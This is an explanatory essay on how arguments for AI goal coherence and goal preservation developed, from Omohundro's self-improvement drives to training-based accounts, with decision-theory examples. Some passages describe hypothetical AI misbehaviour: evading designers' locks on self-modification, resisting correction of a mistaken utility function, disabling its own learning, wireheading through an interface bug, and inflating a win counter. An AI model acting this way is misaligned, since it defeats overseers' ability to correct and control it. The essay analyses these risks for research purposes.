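# How arguments about AI risk moved the source of coherent goals from self-modification to training

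## What coherent goals are, and three ways an AI could come to have them

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that a very capable system will pursue certain outcomes consistently. The consistency matters as much as the goals, because a system that works towards a result and then against it gets little done. A system that keeps working towards the same result, around every obstacle, becomes dangerous if people do not want that result.

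Writers on AI risk have disagreed about where such consistency would come from. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a self-improving AI would find and fix the conflicts among its own preferences. Later writers have pointed instead to the training that produces the AI and the competition it faces. Both kinds of argument use terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

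### Preferences, utilities and goals

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Theorists disagree about whether the ranking exists inside the agent or only summarizes the agent's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a kind of judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them.

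A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry and has to carry it whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but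 taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function therefore has to capture how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together well enough for an observer to describe it as maximizing one expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utility. Rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximize it, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, and need not even have the concept. An agent is goal-directed if it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes across many situations. A good part of the debate is about whether agents with one of these properties also have the other.

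Any preferences an AI has come from some process. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The standard way to set those numbers is gradient descent. A training program scores the network's output, calculates for each number whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the score, shifts every number slightly in the better direction, and repeats this many times.

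In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions, such as moves in a game or replies in a conversation, and a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely, often by gradient descent. Neither procedure requires the network to have any information about being trained.

Self-modification, or self-revision, is a deliberate change that an AI makes to its own preferences or code, or to the successors it builds. The AI needs some idea of what is wrong with itself before it can begin.

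### A money pump

The standard illustration of incoherence is an agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose it holds A and is willing to pay 0.2 units of money to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader offers it B in exchange for A plus 0.2, then C for B plus 0.2, then A for C plus 0.2. The agent accepts all three trades because it considers each an improvement, and it ends up with A again, having lost 0.6. If it learns nothing, five rounds cost it 3. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

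No utility function fits this agent, because the function would need U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C), which together imply the contradiction U(A) > U(A).

Reversing any one of the preferences stops the pump, but the agent's final ranking depends on which one it reverses. If it reverses its preference for A over C, it ranks C first, then B, then A. If it reverses its preference for C over B, it ranks B first. If it reverses its preference for B over A, it ranks A first. All three resulting agents are coherent but want different things, so we can't infer what an agent will pursue from the fact that it will become coherent.

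### What the expected utility theorem establishes

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the description "maximizes expected utility" if and only if they meet four conditions. The conditions concern lotteries, meaning any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets them out in roughly this way:

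- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative to winning is the same Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

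The trader's victim fails transitivity. It ranks C above B and B above A, yet it ranks A above C.

The economist Isaiah Andrews stresses in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that theorems of this form hold in both directions. Any agent that maximizes expected utility meets the conditions. More strikingly, if an agent meets the conditions, some utility function accounts for its choices. But the result doesn't restrict which function that is. Andrews points out that an agent can pass every test of coherence and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

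Von Neumann and Morgenstern described coherent agents, but their theorem also doesn't show how anything comes to meet its conditions, or whether any particular agent meets them. Similarly, a proof that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles doesn't show how to make such a triangle, or whether a given triangle has equal sides.

Money pumps seem to give an incoherent agent a reason to change, because it keeps losing money. Thornley objects that exploitation does not appear in the theorem, and that money-pump arguments need extra assumptions, some of them doubtful. His main case concerns completeness. An agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg does not make it prefer the egg. Such an agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone,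 and end up a dollar short.

But it does not have to, because it could follow a rule of never choosing anything it ranks strictly below an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg without the dollar. Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The rule protects the agent from this kind of pump without closing its gap, so the agent still violates completeness and does not count as an expected utility maximizer.

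### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Writers on AI risk often used these results to argue that a highly intelligent machine would look like an expected utility maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that people would not be able to see it if a machine far smarter than them still ran in circles somewhere because avoiding the circle took too much computation. So they may as well think of the machine as having coherent preferences.

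In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this tells us almost nothing about how the machine will behave. Even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to any complete history of the world in which the robot does what it in fact does at each point, and 0 to every other history. A function like this can be constructed for any behaviour, so learning that something maximizes expected utility rules out no behaviour and does not show that the thing is goal-directed. Shah did think that people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he argued that this expectation has to rest on facts about the people and processes that build AI, because the theorem doesn't support it.

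The trick relies on a freedom that the theory allows. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This could be described as a money pump run by the airline, but the traveller just wanted to spend some time in Paris. Similarly, the agent that paid 0.6 to get back to A might have wanted to hold each item for a while. We cannot tell from its trades alone whether it lost anything, because that depends on what it values.

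Grace accepts all this but still thinks coherence matters, for two reasons. First, a consideration can make some behaviour more probable without making any behaviour impossible. Second, and more central to her argument, coherence concerns the fit between what an agent does and what goes on inside it. An outsider may be able to invent a utility function for the twitching creature, which she calls Alex. But suppose the twitching comes from a conflict between Alex's actual preferences. Then Alex is incoherent whatever utility function the outsider invents, and if it can notice and fix the problem, its behaviour will change.

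She also gives a more realistic case. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and cannot go to the morning classes. The program may simply enjoy agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, and it weighs those two aims differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to stop.

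Grace guesses that after these repairs an agent would resemble its old self with less internal conflict. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it would probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It would be unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less, like a company that stops replacing its chief executive with someone who has opposite plans, and so it would push harder in whatever direction it was already going. On this view, agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, even though neither change logically requires the other.

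She offers these as plausible hypotheses, but writes, "We don't know how strong such forces are." Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and have not done so. For example, many people's preferences still violate independence in the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between gambles.

Grace's reply needs preferences that exist apart from behaviour, but she concedes that it isn't obvious what inside a machine would count as one, and she does not fully resolve the difficulty. She suggests that an internal feature might qualify if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is close to the definition of being goal-directed. So her argument is best read as saying that an agent that already has goals to some degree will face pressure to have them more thoroughly. A follow-up page from her group, AI Impacts'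 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accepts that restriction by exempting entities that have no preferences of the relevant kind. It also allows that the rest may be pressured "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Shah's point about logic therefore survives, and Grace adds a claim about causes that someone has to check case by case.

### Three routes to coherence

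Coherence arguments need some mechanism to affect a real AI. As Grace puts it, they are not going to "fly in from the platonic realm" and improve anybody. She names three possible mechanisms.

An agent may make its own preferences coherent, but AI Impacts lists demanding conditions for this. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The likely loss has to be large enough to be worth its attention, and the agent has to be able to change its preferences. It also has to conclude that they need changing. The agent that lost 0.6 could equally conclude that the loss was fine, since it approved of each of the three trades that produced it.

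The pressure towards consistency may instead act on the process that makes the agent. Developers can design for consistency, or they can use a procedure that keeps whatever scores well, which removes inconsistent behaviour to the extent that it lowers the score. The second route is called training selection, and its main forms are gradient descent and reinforcement learning. Developers can also train for consistency deliberately. Andrews proposes giving a language model made-up choice problems, measuring how far its answers depart from the conditions of a representation theorem, and adding the size of the departure to its training as a penalty. Developers would not have to specify the right answers, because the penalty would depend only on how well the answers fit together.

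Finally, competitive selection may favor coherent agents over incoherent ones. If systems that waste money or effort lose users, funding or conflicts to systems that do not, the population becomes more coherent over time, even if no individual system changes.

Grace worked out only the case of self-reform. She expected the other two to be similar but said she had not thought them through. Later arguments about AI risk depend far more on training and competition than on self-reform, so the main issue for them is whether those two cases are in fact similar to it. Three questions help to compare the routes.

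Self-modification, training and competition change an AI by different standards. An agent that modifies itself does so by its own standards, while training works by a standard that the developers choose. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. That preference isn't incoherent, so the AI has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change it. Competition instead favours whatever helps a system last and spread, and Grace suspects that this would mostly be consistency about the resources needed for survival.

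How an agent becomes coherent affects which situations the change covers. An agent that surveys all its preferences could in principle find a conflict that has never caused it a loss, whereas training acts only on the situations that come up in training. If a developer only ever offers swaps between A and B and between B and C, the agent that prefers A to C is never offered the third trade, so it never completes the circle or loses anything by it. In much the same way, a competitor can keep conflicting preferences that no rival has yet learned to exploit.

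A change in an agent's behaviour may not reach its internal structure. Suppose the agent with circular preferences keeps all three of them but adopts Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. Starting from A, it pays 0.2 for B, then refuses C because it has given up A and ranks A above C. An agent that had really reversed its preference for C over B would make the same trades from A. But if both agents start with B and are offered C for 0.2, the one following Thornley's rule pays, while the one with the reversed preference declines.

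## How a self-improving AI was expected to repair its own preferences

In talks and papers in 2007 and 2008, Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would repair its own preferences. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself. He told an audience at Stanford that no such system existed yet, but that he knew of at least five groups working on one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and related talks, he argued that these machines would be predictable even though they could change any part of themselves. He expected machines with very different designs to revise themselves into the same kind of agent, an expected utility maximizer. Economic theory would then describe them better than it describes people.

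### From a goal to a utility function

The argument starts with a system that has a goal. Omohundro's conference paper (2008) opens with a robot that only plays chess, which sounds harmless. In a short talk on the paper, posted in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, he called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition applied to any goal and any kind of system, whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

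For almost any goal, improving its own software or hardware is among the most valuable things such a system can do. If it plays chess, for example, winning one more game helps it once, but a faster way of searching for moves helps in every later game.

Self-modification is among the most dangerous things a self-improving AI can do. If a modification slightly changes its goals, it will spend the rest of its existence pursuing something it does not now want. So it has to study itself before it changes anything. Omohundro's self-improving system has a model of its own program, programming language, hardware, and logic. It can write new code, watch itself run the code, and work out what a change would do.

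The system also has to establish what its goals are. Its designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm that happens to play good chess. But the system can foresee that later versions of itself will also make modifications, and those versions can only serve its present goals if it has stated them clearly. When it tries to state them, it may find that they compete. In Omohundro's example, the chess machine is also meant to play checkers. Each time it acts, it has to choose which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. A utility function does this for all possible outcomes.

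Once the system understands itself this well, it can find preferences that waste its resources. Omohundro's usual example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it burns fuel driving in a circle. He thought cases involving chance were more important. Suppose an agent believes that each horse in a two-horse race has a 0.6 chance of winning. It will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the first horse wins, and 0.6 for the same ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes in 1.2 and pays out 1, whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls such an arrangement a Dutch bet.

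A system that finds a weakness in its preferences has an incentive to remove it. Omohundro held that a system with no such weaknesses must behave as an expected utility maximizer, so this behavior is the limit of self-improvement.

He did not think designers could stop the process by locking the system out of its own code. If changing itself would serve its goals, the system would look for a way around the lock. It could build a separate agent to run the improved program, or add a layer of software on top of itself and modify only that. Giving it a revulsion against editing its own code would not help either, because it could still use the same workarounds.

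### Vulnerabilities in place of axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the theorists who extended their work, began with axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. In a September 2007 talk in San Francisco (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), Omohundro pointed out that this is a weak basis for prediction, because an AI that developed in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey the axioms. He thought it would be more convincing to show that disobeying them leaves the AI worse off.

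So he rebuilt the argument on what he called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because every computation and every physical task requires them. Even an agent that does not care whether its preferences satisfy an axiom can achieve less of almost anything it does care about if it wastes these resources.

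The change turns a claim about how agents ought to choose into one about what would cause them to change. It also makes the argument depend on the agent's own point of view. Like Grace's traveller to Paris, an agent that enjoys the drive around San Francisco Bay has no vulnerability.

### The bird and the bumper

Omohundro thought that competition, as well as self-examination, makes behaviour more rational. In a market, people can make money by exploiting a flaw in someone's reasoning, which pushes the victim to reason better. Competing species also gain by exploiting each other's irrational behaviour, and natural selection tends to remove it. But markets and evolution put pressure only on the flaws that competitors are exploiting at the time.

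Omohundro illustrated this with a male bird he had watched, which mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a competitor. The bird attacked the reflection for hours to defend its territory, and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not prepared it for shiny bumpers. If its ancestors had lived among them, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring than males that spent their days attacking them, and the habit would have died out. Omohundro explained human irrationality in the same way, saying that people are very rational in situations that arose often during human evolution but make systematic mistakes in many others.

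A self-improving AI could consider situations it had never encountered, find the ones in which it would waste resources, and change itself before it met them. Humans can do little of this, because we can't simply rewrite ourselves when we notice a fault. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving machines to become much more rational than humans and other animals.

The bird does not fit Omohundro's definition of a vulnerability very well. Omohundro counts the month at the bumper as a loss because the bird was not producing offspring or improving his ability to live in the world. That measures the loss by evolutionary success, but the definition requires a loss by the bird's own standard. As far as anyone can tell, the bird wanted the rival gone. He was wrong to think there was a rival in the bumper, but a bird with perfectly consistent preferences and the same false belief would have attacked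 it just as hard. If he could have examined himself, he would have had reason to correct the belief, but no obvious reason to stop defending his territory.

### What the system must already have

*AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's paper as a prediction about generic AI designs. The prediction's accuracy will depend on how many designs have the features that each step of the argument requires.

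Omohundro assumes the system already has goals, since his definition of intelligence includes pursuing one. He explains how goals could become more consistent, but not where they come from, so Shah's point that goal-directedness needs a separate explanation applies here too.

Those goals also have to extend far enough into the future. In Omohundro's account, self-improvement is so valuable because it makes every later action more effective. A program whose only goal is to finish its current task would gain from redesigning itself only if the redesign saved more effort on that task than it took.

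The system then has to find its flaws, which is a very large job. Thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion outcomes, and a coherent agent also has to rank gambles over those outcomes. Omohundro recognized that a fully rational system would have to evaluate even the futures in which it discovers that its concepts were wrong, for example that it should have divided green into blue-green and yellow-green. He doubted that anyone would achieve this in practice. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales discusses a further argument that even behaving exactly as if one maximized expected utility is computationally intractable, whatever the method. Bales does not consider this decisive, because a system could use a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation, though both options have drawbacks.

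Omohundro allowed for the resources that repairs use. He said that the system would have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive", a condition that could leave some flaws in place. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that someone exploits a flaw, and the system would lose 3 units if they did. The expected loss is 0.003 units, so a repair that uses 0.01 units is not worth making. Omohundro's account of how a rational system divides its effort leads to the same conclusion. He told the Stanford audience that thinking about oneself takes resources, and that at some point it is better to act than to think further.

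Bales argues that making an AI completely immune to exploitation would probably take more effort than it is worth. An exploiter has to know about the flaw and be willing and able to use it. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, nobody can profit from them without access to the mineral. People usually exploit others by lying, making threats, or knowing more about something like the stock market, and perfect coherence doesn't protect against any of these. An AI that wanted to protect itself might do better to learn about finance than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

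If this is right, a self-improving AI would differ less from an evolved animal than Omohundro claimed. An AI that weighed the drawbacks of repairing itself would fix the flaws most likely to matter and leave many of the rest. Like an evolved animal, it would be most rational in the situations it was most likely to meet. Bales suggests replacing the original claim with a weaker one like this. The AI would still have an important advantage over the bird, because it could prepare for situations that had not yet harmed it or its ancestors.

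### Choosing among repairs

A system that has found a circle in its preferences and is able to break it may still not want to. Bales shows why with an AI that has circular preferences and is designing its successor. In terms of Omohundro's driver, suppose the AI prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley but builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto, leaving the other two preferences unchanged. The successor won't drive in circles, but it will pay to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley. If the original AI cares about where the driver ends up regardless of who is driving, it considers that a payment to make things worse.

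The value of the repair depends on which choices the successor will face. If it will face all three, breaking the circle may save a lot of fuel. If it will only ever choose between Palo Alto and Berkeley, the circle would do no harm, so the repair would be a net loss.

Omohundro believed that a rational system would protect its utility function because it would judge any change by the goals it already has. The same reasoning seems to imply that a system with circular preferences would protect each of them, since it already has those too. Bales finds it unclear whether we should expect AIs to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. He bases his own version of the argument on the work and selection that go into building AIs.

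There is also more than one way to break a circle, as with the money pump, and Omohundro gives no rule for choosing. He remarked that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. Bales has an example of this, a company board that decides by majority vote. These rankings of three plans, from best to worst, produce the pattern he describes:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
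- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Each of the three members has consistent preferences, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Reversing its preference for Z over X would give it Bob's ranking, reversing X over Y would give it Carol's, and reversing Y over Z would give it Alice's. Any of these repairs would adopt one member's ranking in full and overrule the other two on a point where they agree.

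An AI whose inconsistency came from several competing goals could face the same choice, and its later behaviour would depend on which goal it chose. Omohundro warned that if designers did not give their systems an explicit utility function, the systems would eventually choose one themselves, and people would have no say in it. He urged designers to build one in from the start. His warning implies that self-repair would not lead every system to the goals its designers intended.

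### Options that an agent cannot rank

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system can compare any two outcomes. He acknowledged this in one of his 2007 talks and briefly defended it by saying that the system might face any two outcomes as options and "has to make a choice."

Thornley replies that an agent's choice between two things doesn't show that it ranks one above the other. In his example, an agent has no ranking between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, which he calls a preferential gap, but it will still pick one if it has to.

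Thornley believes that Omohundro's longer 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, is the original source of the claim that only expected utility maximizers are safe from exploitation. He finds two errors in its proof, one of which is that Omohundro overlooks completeness and so confuses having no circles with being transitive. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no view on how A compares with C. Its preferences contain no circle for anyone to exploit, but they aren't transitive, and no utility function fits them.

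Omohundro's other error is overlooking continuity, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Bales looked for a way to exploit agents that violate this condition and found only that such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion, or any smaller risk. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the penny does buy a reduction in risk.

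Omohundro's game-playing machine can be used to show how an agent avoids sure losses without a utility function. Suppose the machine wants to win at both chess and checkers but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers one season to another only if it wins at least as many games of each kind and more games of one kind. There are three possible seasons:

| Season | Chess wins | Checkers wins |
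|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 8 |
| R | 9 | 4 |

The machine prefers P to R but does not rank Q above or below either. A utility function would have to give Q the same value as both P and R, which is impossible because it must give P a higher value than R.

Suppose the machine has P, and someone offers to swap it for Q and then Q for R. If the machine refuses only swaps for something worse than what it has, it could make both and lose a chess win for nothing. Under Thornley's rule, it may still trade P for Q, but it will then refuse R, because R is worse than P, which it has already turned down. It ends up with Q, which it does not consider worse than P, and never has to decide how many chess wins a checkers win is worth.

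Thornley proves that the rule never forces such a machine to act against its preferences. Suppose the rule excluded R because R is worse than P, and left only some season S that the machine likes less than R. Then S would also be worse than P, so the rule would have excluded it too. The machine can therefore get stuck only if every remaining option is worse than something it has given up. If it knows which offers are coming, it can avoid that position.

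### Replies to the objection

Some replies to Thornley are about what counts as a theorem. One critic commented on his post with a short proof about an agent that puts a price on every switch between states of the world. If nobody can make money by leading this agent through a cycle of switches, and it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, then it must demand payment to move from state 3 back to state 1. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences. The proof assumes completeness, as the critic had already said, because an agent that can price every switch has no gaps in its preferences. The critic still objected that a plain-English summary of a theorem can't be expected to list every assumption.

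Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers a more systematic defence. He asks whether an otherwise rational agent that breaks one of the conditions would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced. Thornley answers that an agent with incomplete preferences might do this, but that its preferences never force it to. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent. Gustafsson's question also differs from Omohundro's. A single possible situation may be enough to show that certain preferences are irrational, but an AI that must spend resources to repair its preferences also needs to know how likely that situation is.

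Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't develop the point. He wants to predict how an AI will behave, and he takes Thornley to be asking how it actually makes decisions. Someone who saw the machine swap P for Q and then refuse R could conclude that it values one checkers win as much as two chess wins. That description fits what the machine did, because it makes P worth 18, Q worth 21 and R worth 17. But, as with the circular agent that adopted Thornley's rule, the description can fail when the machine starts somewhere else. If it starts with Q, it may accept R, which an agent that used those values would refuse.

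Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. An AI that learned to imitate human values might copy the gaps in them. An AI that always falls back on doing nothing in unfamiliar situations might also have gaps, since it would not be ranking the options it met there. Thornley only needs such systems to be possible, because he is arguing that the threat of exploitation does not rule them out. To predict that advanced AI will have gaps, someone would have to show that developers are likely to build such systems.

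A self-improving AI might also fill the gaps in its preferences because it would lose little by doing so. Breaking a circle requires giving up a preference, but filling a gap does not. If the game-playing machine decides that a checkers win is worth two chess wins, it will still prefer P to R, and it will no longer have to remember every option it has turned down. Omohundro made a similar point about circles, arguing that an AI loses little by adopting a utility function and that having one makes circles impossible. But the machine would have just as much reason to adopt a different exchange rate. If it valued the two kinds of win equally, P would be worth 14 and Q 13, and it would keep P instead of taking Q.

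## Why a self-modifying AI was expected to keep its goals

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to protect the utility function it ended up with, because it would judge any further change by the goals it already had.

### Judging new goals by the old ones

Suppose an agent has the utility function U and could adopt a different one, U′. It compares two expected utilities:

E[U | keep U] and E[U | adopt U′]

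Both are measured by U. The new function U′ affects the comparison only through what the agent would do after adopting it.

Yudkowsky's usual example is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered and is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Suppose the pill works nine times in ten, and that he will murder five people if he takes it and it works, and nobody otherwise. If U is minus the number of murders, taking the pill has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 and refusing has 0, so he refuses. He makes this choice by his current values, even though the man he would become likes murder and would score the pill at 4.5 and refusing at 0.

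The argument applies to any goal whose achievement depends on what the agent does later. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AI that makes paperclips and could switch to making thumbtacks. The AI would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would probably be the one it already has.

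According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an agent will want stable preferences if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. It doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation or any special attachment to its goals. Keeping its preferences stable also takes skill. An agent that can't predict what a rewrite of its code will do might change its goals by accident, or might be too cautious to rewrite itself at all.

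### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve of building a successor that thinks the same way in that respect. It is reflectively stable if, given a free choice of successors or changes to its own code, it would build only such a successor. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough.

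Suppose a satisficer wants at least 100 paperclips. It would approve of a successor that is also a satisficer and would make 120. It would also approve of a successor that makes as many paperclips as possible and would make 10,000, since that meets the target too. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent, because it approves of a successor like itself, but not reflectively stable, because it also approves of a different kind. Given the same choice, a maximizer would build only the second successor.

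Both possible successors value paperclips, so the satisficer may keep valuing paperclips but lose its moderation. Developers who build an AI with modest aims can't assume that its successors' aims will be modest, even if the AI never acts against its own standards.

Many different utility functions are reflectively stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and a paperclip maximizer would refuse one that made it care about people. Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), contrasts such goals with ordinary defects. If an AI can't beat people at poker, has trouble with general relativity, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, we would expect it to fix the problem as it gets better at understanding the world. But an AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no reason of its own to change that, even if it knows everything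 about people.

Yudkowsky thinks the same is probably true of some other features, such as an agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence. An agent with a strange prior would use it to judge any proposed replacement, and would normally want its successors to have the same prior, updated on the evidence so far. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason why his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied problems like decision theory instead of computer vision, where a capable AI could be expected to correct its own mistakes.

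According to the goal-preservation argument, an AI will tend to keep whatever goals it has when it becomes able to redesign itself. The argument doesn't imply that the AI will have good goals, or any particular goals.

### Which agents keep their goals

The argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees that different goals would make it act differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens if either assumption fails. In its model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function, or the policy for selecting actions, that it will use from the next step on. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay. Its total utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

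One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step depends on whether it made a legal move and whether either player just won. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Everitt and colleagues define three ways in which an agent could evaluate that command:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
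- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that the change will alter its behaviour.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the maximum is 10. The agent expects 0.6 per step if it goes on trying to win. If it stops caring about chess, it expects its later moves to earn 0.1 per step by the original standard. The three agents then value their options as follows:

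| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Uses the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 is 0.6 for the present move, which it makes before the change takes effect, plus 0.9 for all later moves combined.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always satisfied is optimal, and in the worst case the agent will care only about surviving to enjoy it. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it could damage its own circuits. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will be equally good by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

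The last result allows harmless changes, such as code that makes the same choices faster, so designers wouldn't need to penalize self-modification itself. It also strengthens an earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, who had shown only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Even ignorant agents have such a policy, but they also have optimal policies that ruin them.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by the original utility function, since they are defined as maximizing it. But the other two cases show that intelligence alone doesn't lead an agent to preserve its goals. A more capable hedonistic agent would get rid of its goals more efficiently. Omohundro's prediction therefore applies to agents that evaluate their futures in the realistic way, and it takes a separate argument to show that advanced AIs will be among them.

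An agent that keeps its goal can still satisfy it in a way its designers never wanted, because they may have given it the wrong goal. Omohundro described a chess machine with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can increase the number directly without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise set aside reinforcement learners that maximize only expected reward.

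Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent can preserve its current goals even when its designers don't want it to. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they built it to revise its utility function as it learns what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning, because a later version that pursued something else would do worse by its current utility function. It might also stop exploring. Designers sometimes make an agent try actions that seem inferior so that it can discover errors in its beliefs about the world, but those actions lower its expected utility according to its current beliefs, so it has a reason to remove the feature.

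### When a change of goals serves the present ones

Omohundro recognized three exceptions to goal preservation. All three arise because an AI's utility function is a physical thing that takes up storage and that others may be able to inspect.

Omohundro described cases in which an AI would change its own utility function. In one, the utility function is about itself. For example, an AI might value having its stored utility function equal zero for as long as possible, which it could best achieve by replacing that function. Omohundro thought nobody was likely to want such a system. In another, the utility function takes up a lot of storage, so the AI deletes parts it expects never to need. He considered this unlikely too.

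He found the third more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. An AI in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that wastes its own resources, and show this to its opponent. Without the desire, it would have no reason to retaliate after an attack, because retaliation would only use up resources. An opponent who knew this might attack. If the opponent can see that the AI really does want revenge, it may not attack, and the AI then achieves more of its original goals.

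The comparison that led Gandhi to refuse the pill can also lead him to take it. Suppose someone will murder ten people unless Gandhi takes the pill. Refusing then has an expected utility of −10, while taking it still has −4.5, so Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, takes it.

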